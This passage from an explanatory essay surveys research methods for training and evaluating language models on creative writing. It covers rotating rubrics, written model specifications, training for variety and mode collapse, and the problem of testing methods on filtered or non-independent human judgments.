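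One remedy is to keep changing the target during training, starting with one criterion and adding another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the rest. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, kept improving for more than 1,000 steps this way. It also kept 93% of the original randomness in its word choices, compared with 73% under a fixed rubric.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained model and one from its starting version, and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, which is unusually strong agreement for creative writing. If each had simply picked the trained model 70.5% of the time regardless of the stories, they would all have agreed on only about 38%, so they must have been responding to the stories themselves. But the comparison was between a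 small model and an improved version of itself, where differences may be easier to see than between two excellent stories.

A rubric makes judgments steadier by fixing the criteria in advance, but choosing those criteria is still a personal judgment. Motwani and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, and one example is whether a story has a clear plot structure. Ariosto would lose points on this criterion, although the readers Hume described loved his interrupted and incoherent tales. A judge who applied it consistently would be wrong about Ariosto every time.

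Their tests of different orders also show that results depend heavily on decisions unrelated to taste. Training with three random orders of the same criteria gave win rates of 51%, 62% and 72% against the starting model on one benchmark. Elo ratings on the same benchmark, which place all the tested models on one scale, ranked the three orders in reverse.

Developers can test how personal a rubric is by asking several people to write one independently. If the rubrics rank new stories similarly, the criteria probably capture something the writers share. If they don't, using one rubric favors its writer's taste, and averaging them produces the compromise between tastes that rubrics seemed to avoid.

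### Stating the target in words

A developer can also write down how it wants the model to behave overall. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Outsiders can read and criticise these documents, which they can't do with the scores inside a reward model.

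Written instructions can settle some questions that preference data leave open. For example, a developer could write that the intended reader's taste comes before the user's, that a model should offer several different ideas when someone asks for inspiration, or that it should ask who a poem is for.

A general instruction to write with originality would not be enough, because someone still has to decide whether a particular ending is original or merely odd. AI judges are bad at this, and one rated scrambled words as more creative than a real story. Experts can't easily solve the problem by writing longer instructions. For most of the experts Lin and colleagues studied, adding the expert's stated criteria made a model worse at predicting that expert's judgments. Written instructions also need examples, and choosing those is again a matter of taste.

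### Training for variety

Even if developers scored individual stories with perfect accuracy, a model trained on those scores could still write the same excellent story every time. Verbalized sampling recovers some variety by changing the prompt, but developers can also train the model for variety.

Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CreativeInstruct*, draw on the fact that a model's output is more varied before post-training. They generated 12,000 answers to writing requests by switching between versions of a model from before and after post-training. The post-trained version supplied punctuation and words where the next choice was fairly certain, and the earlier version supplied words where many continuations were possible. They put markers around the earlier version's passages and trained the post-trained model on these answers. It learned to insert the markers itself and to write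 more freely between them.

The share of names that were unique among stories for the same request rose from 18% to 37% with Llama 3.1 8B. Three students then compared sets of five stories from the new model and the ordinary one. Comparing sets tests variety better than comparing single stories, because a reader can notice when several stories begin with the same sentence. The students judged the new model's set more creative 70.3% of the time. They judged it more diverse 57.4% of the time, which could be chance.

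Sahu and colleagues measured agreement on the 14 of the 50 requests that all three students judged. Kappa was 0.72 for creativity, 0.417 for diversity and −0.167 for quality. For creativity, this means that all three agreed on 11 or 12 of the 14 requests. For quality, if the students chose each model about equally often, all three agreed on about 2, when coin tosses would give 3 or 4. The students had no detectable shared taste in quality, but 14 requests are too few to show that their tastes were opposed.

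The agreement on creativity is therefore puzzling, because the paper treats creativity as a combination of diversity and quality. The students may have shared a simpler idea of creativity, such as how surprising the stories were.

Sahu and colleagues dropped the human ratings of quality and relied on automatic ones, which gave mixed results. The reward model trained on expert edits scored the new method's stories higher for four of the five models tested, but an AI judge rated the stories less coherent and less relevant to the request for all five. The reward model was trained on paragraphs alone, so it may not have detected when a well-written story was off topic.

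In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) start earlier, in pretraining. They put short labels before each passage, giving details such as its topic, location and characters, so the model learns to choose a subject and then write about it. Post-training teaches the model to write answers that fit the labels, but doesn't change how the model chooses those labels. A model asked for a story can then pick from the range of subjects in its pretraining data, even if most of its example answers in post-training are about lighthouse keepers.

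In the largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, training with the labels recovered about 85% of the variety lost to ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. It recovered 56% and 73% in the two smaller models. The labels have to be there from the start, since adding them only in post-training recovered much less.

More varied subjects don't guarantee better stories. One sample introduces a woman called Amira and a shadowy figure, then gives their names as Mir Hussein and Abbey. Springer and colleagues found that the method gave more variety at the same quality, but they used the same Qwen model to write the labels, measure the variety and judge the quality. They also tested the method only in training on example answers, so a later round of preference training could still narrow the choice of subjects.

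To judge how much variety is enough, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares a model with the people it should resemble. It measures the chance that two answers to the same question are identical, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible answers. If people split evenly between two answers, that chance is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If a model gives one of those answers 90% of the time and the other 10%, the chance is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so its answers match 1.64 times as often as people's do.

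Researchers fine-tuned four models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. Small amounts of data sometimes moved models further from the human level, and the ratio of one model that started near it first rose to 2.2. On programming problems, two of the models began with too much variety, and fine-tuning reduced it.

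A model can match the amount of variety in people's answers without matching the answers themselves. If it gives answer A 90% of the time and people give answer B 90% of the time, both get the same score. Stories would also need a measure of similarity, because two stories are almost never identical. And if the target is everything people write, it includes both dull and good stories. Skobelev and colleagues show that fine-tuning can copy a population's variety, but developers still have to choose the population.

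### Testing a method on the judgments it is meant to fix

Each of these methods needs a test of whether the writing improved, and that test usually depends on the same kind of unstable judgment the method was meant to cope with. When the students in the CreativeInstruct experiment couldn't agree on quality, the researchers turned to a reward model whose scores come from expert edits. That model had matched the crowd's verdicts only 51% of the time. For part of their study, Motwani and colleagues define quality as the score GPT-5.2 gives.

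Some tests also remove disagreement before they start. Wang and colleagues had three people annotate 350 examples of creative writing and kept the 207 on which they agreed. This makes sense for checking whether a judge gets the clear cases right, but it can greatly inflate accuracy. If readers split 70 to 30 on every pair of stories, a reward model that always picks the more popular story matches the majority of three readers 78% of the time. If the test keeps only the pairs on which all three agree, it discards 63% of the pairs, and the same reward model scores 93%.

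Developers still need human judgment, but they can test a method on judgments that weren't used to build it. For example, they could train on screenwriters' choices and test on those of novelists and general readers, keep the disputed pairs, and ask some of the readers again a month later. The models fine-tuned on single authors' books passed a test of this kind with both trained and general readers. Without a second group of readers, developers can't tell whether a method has improved the writing more broadly or only learned the taste of the people who trained it.
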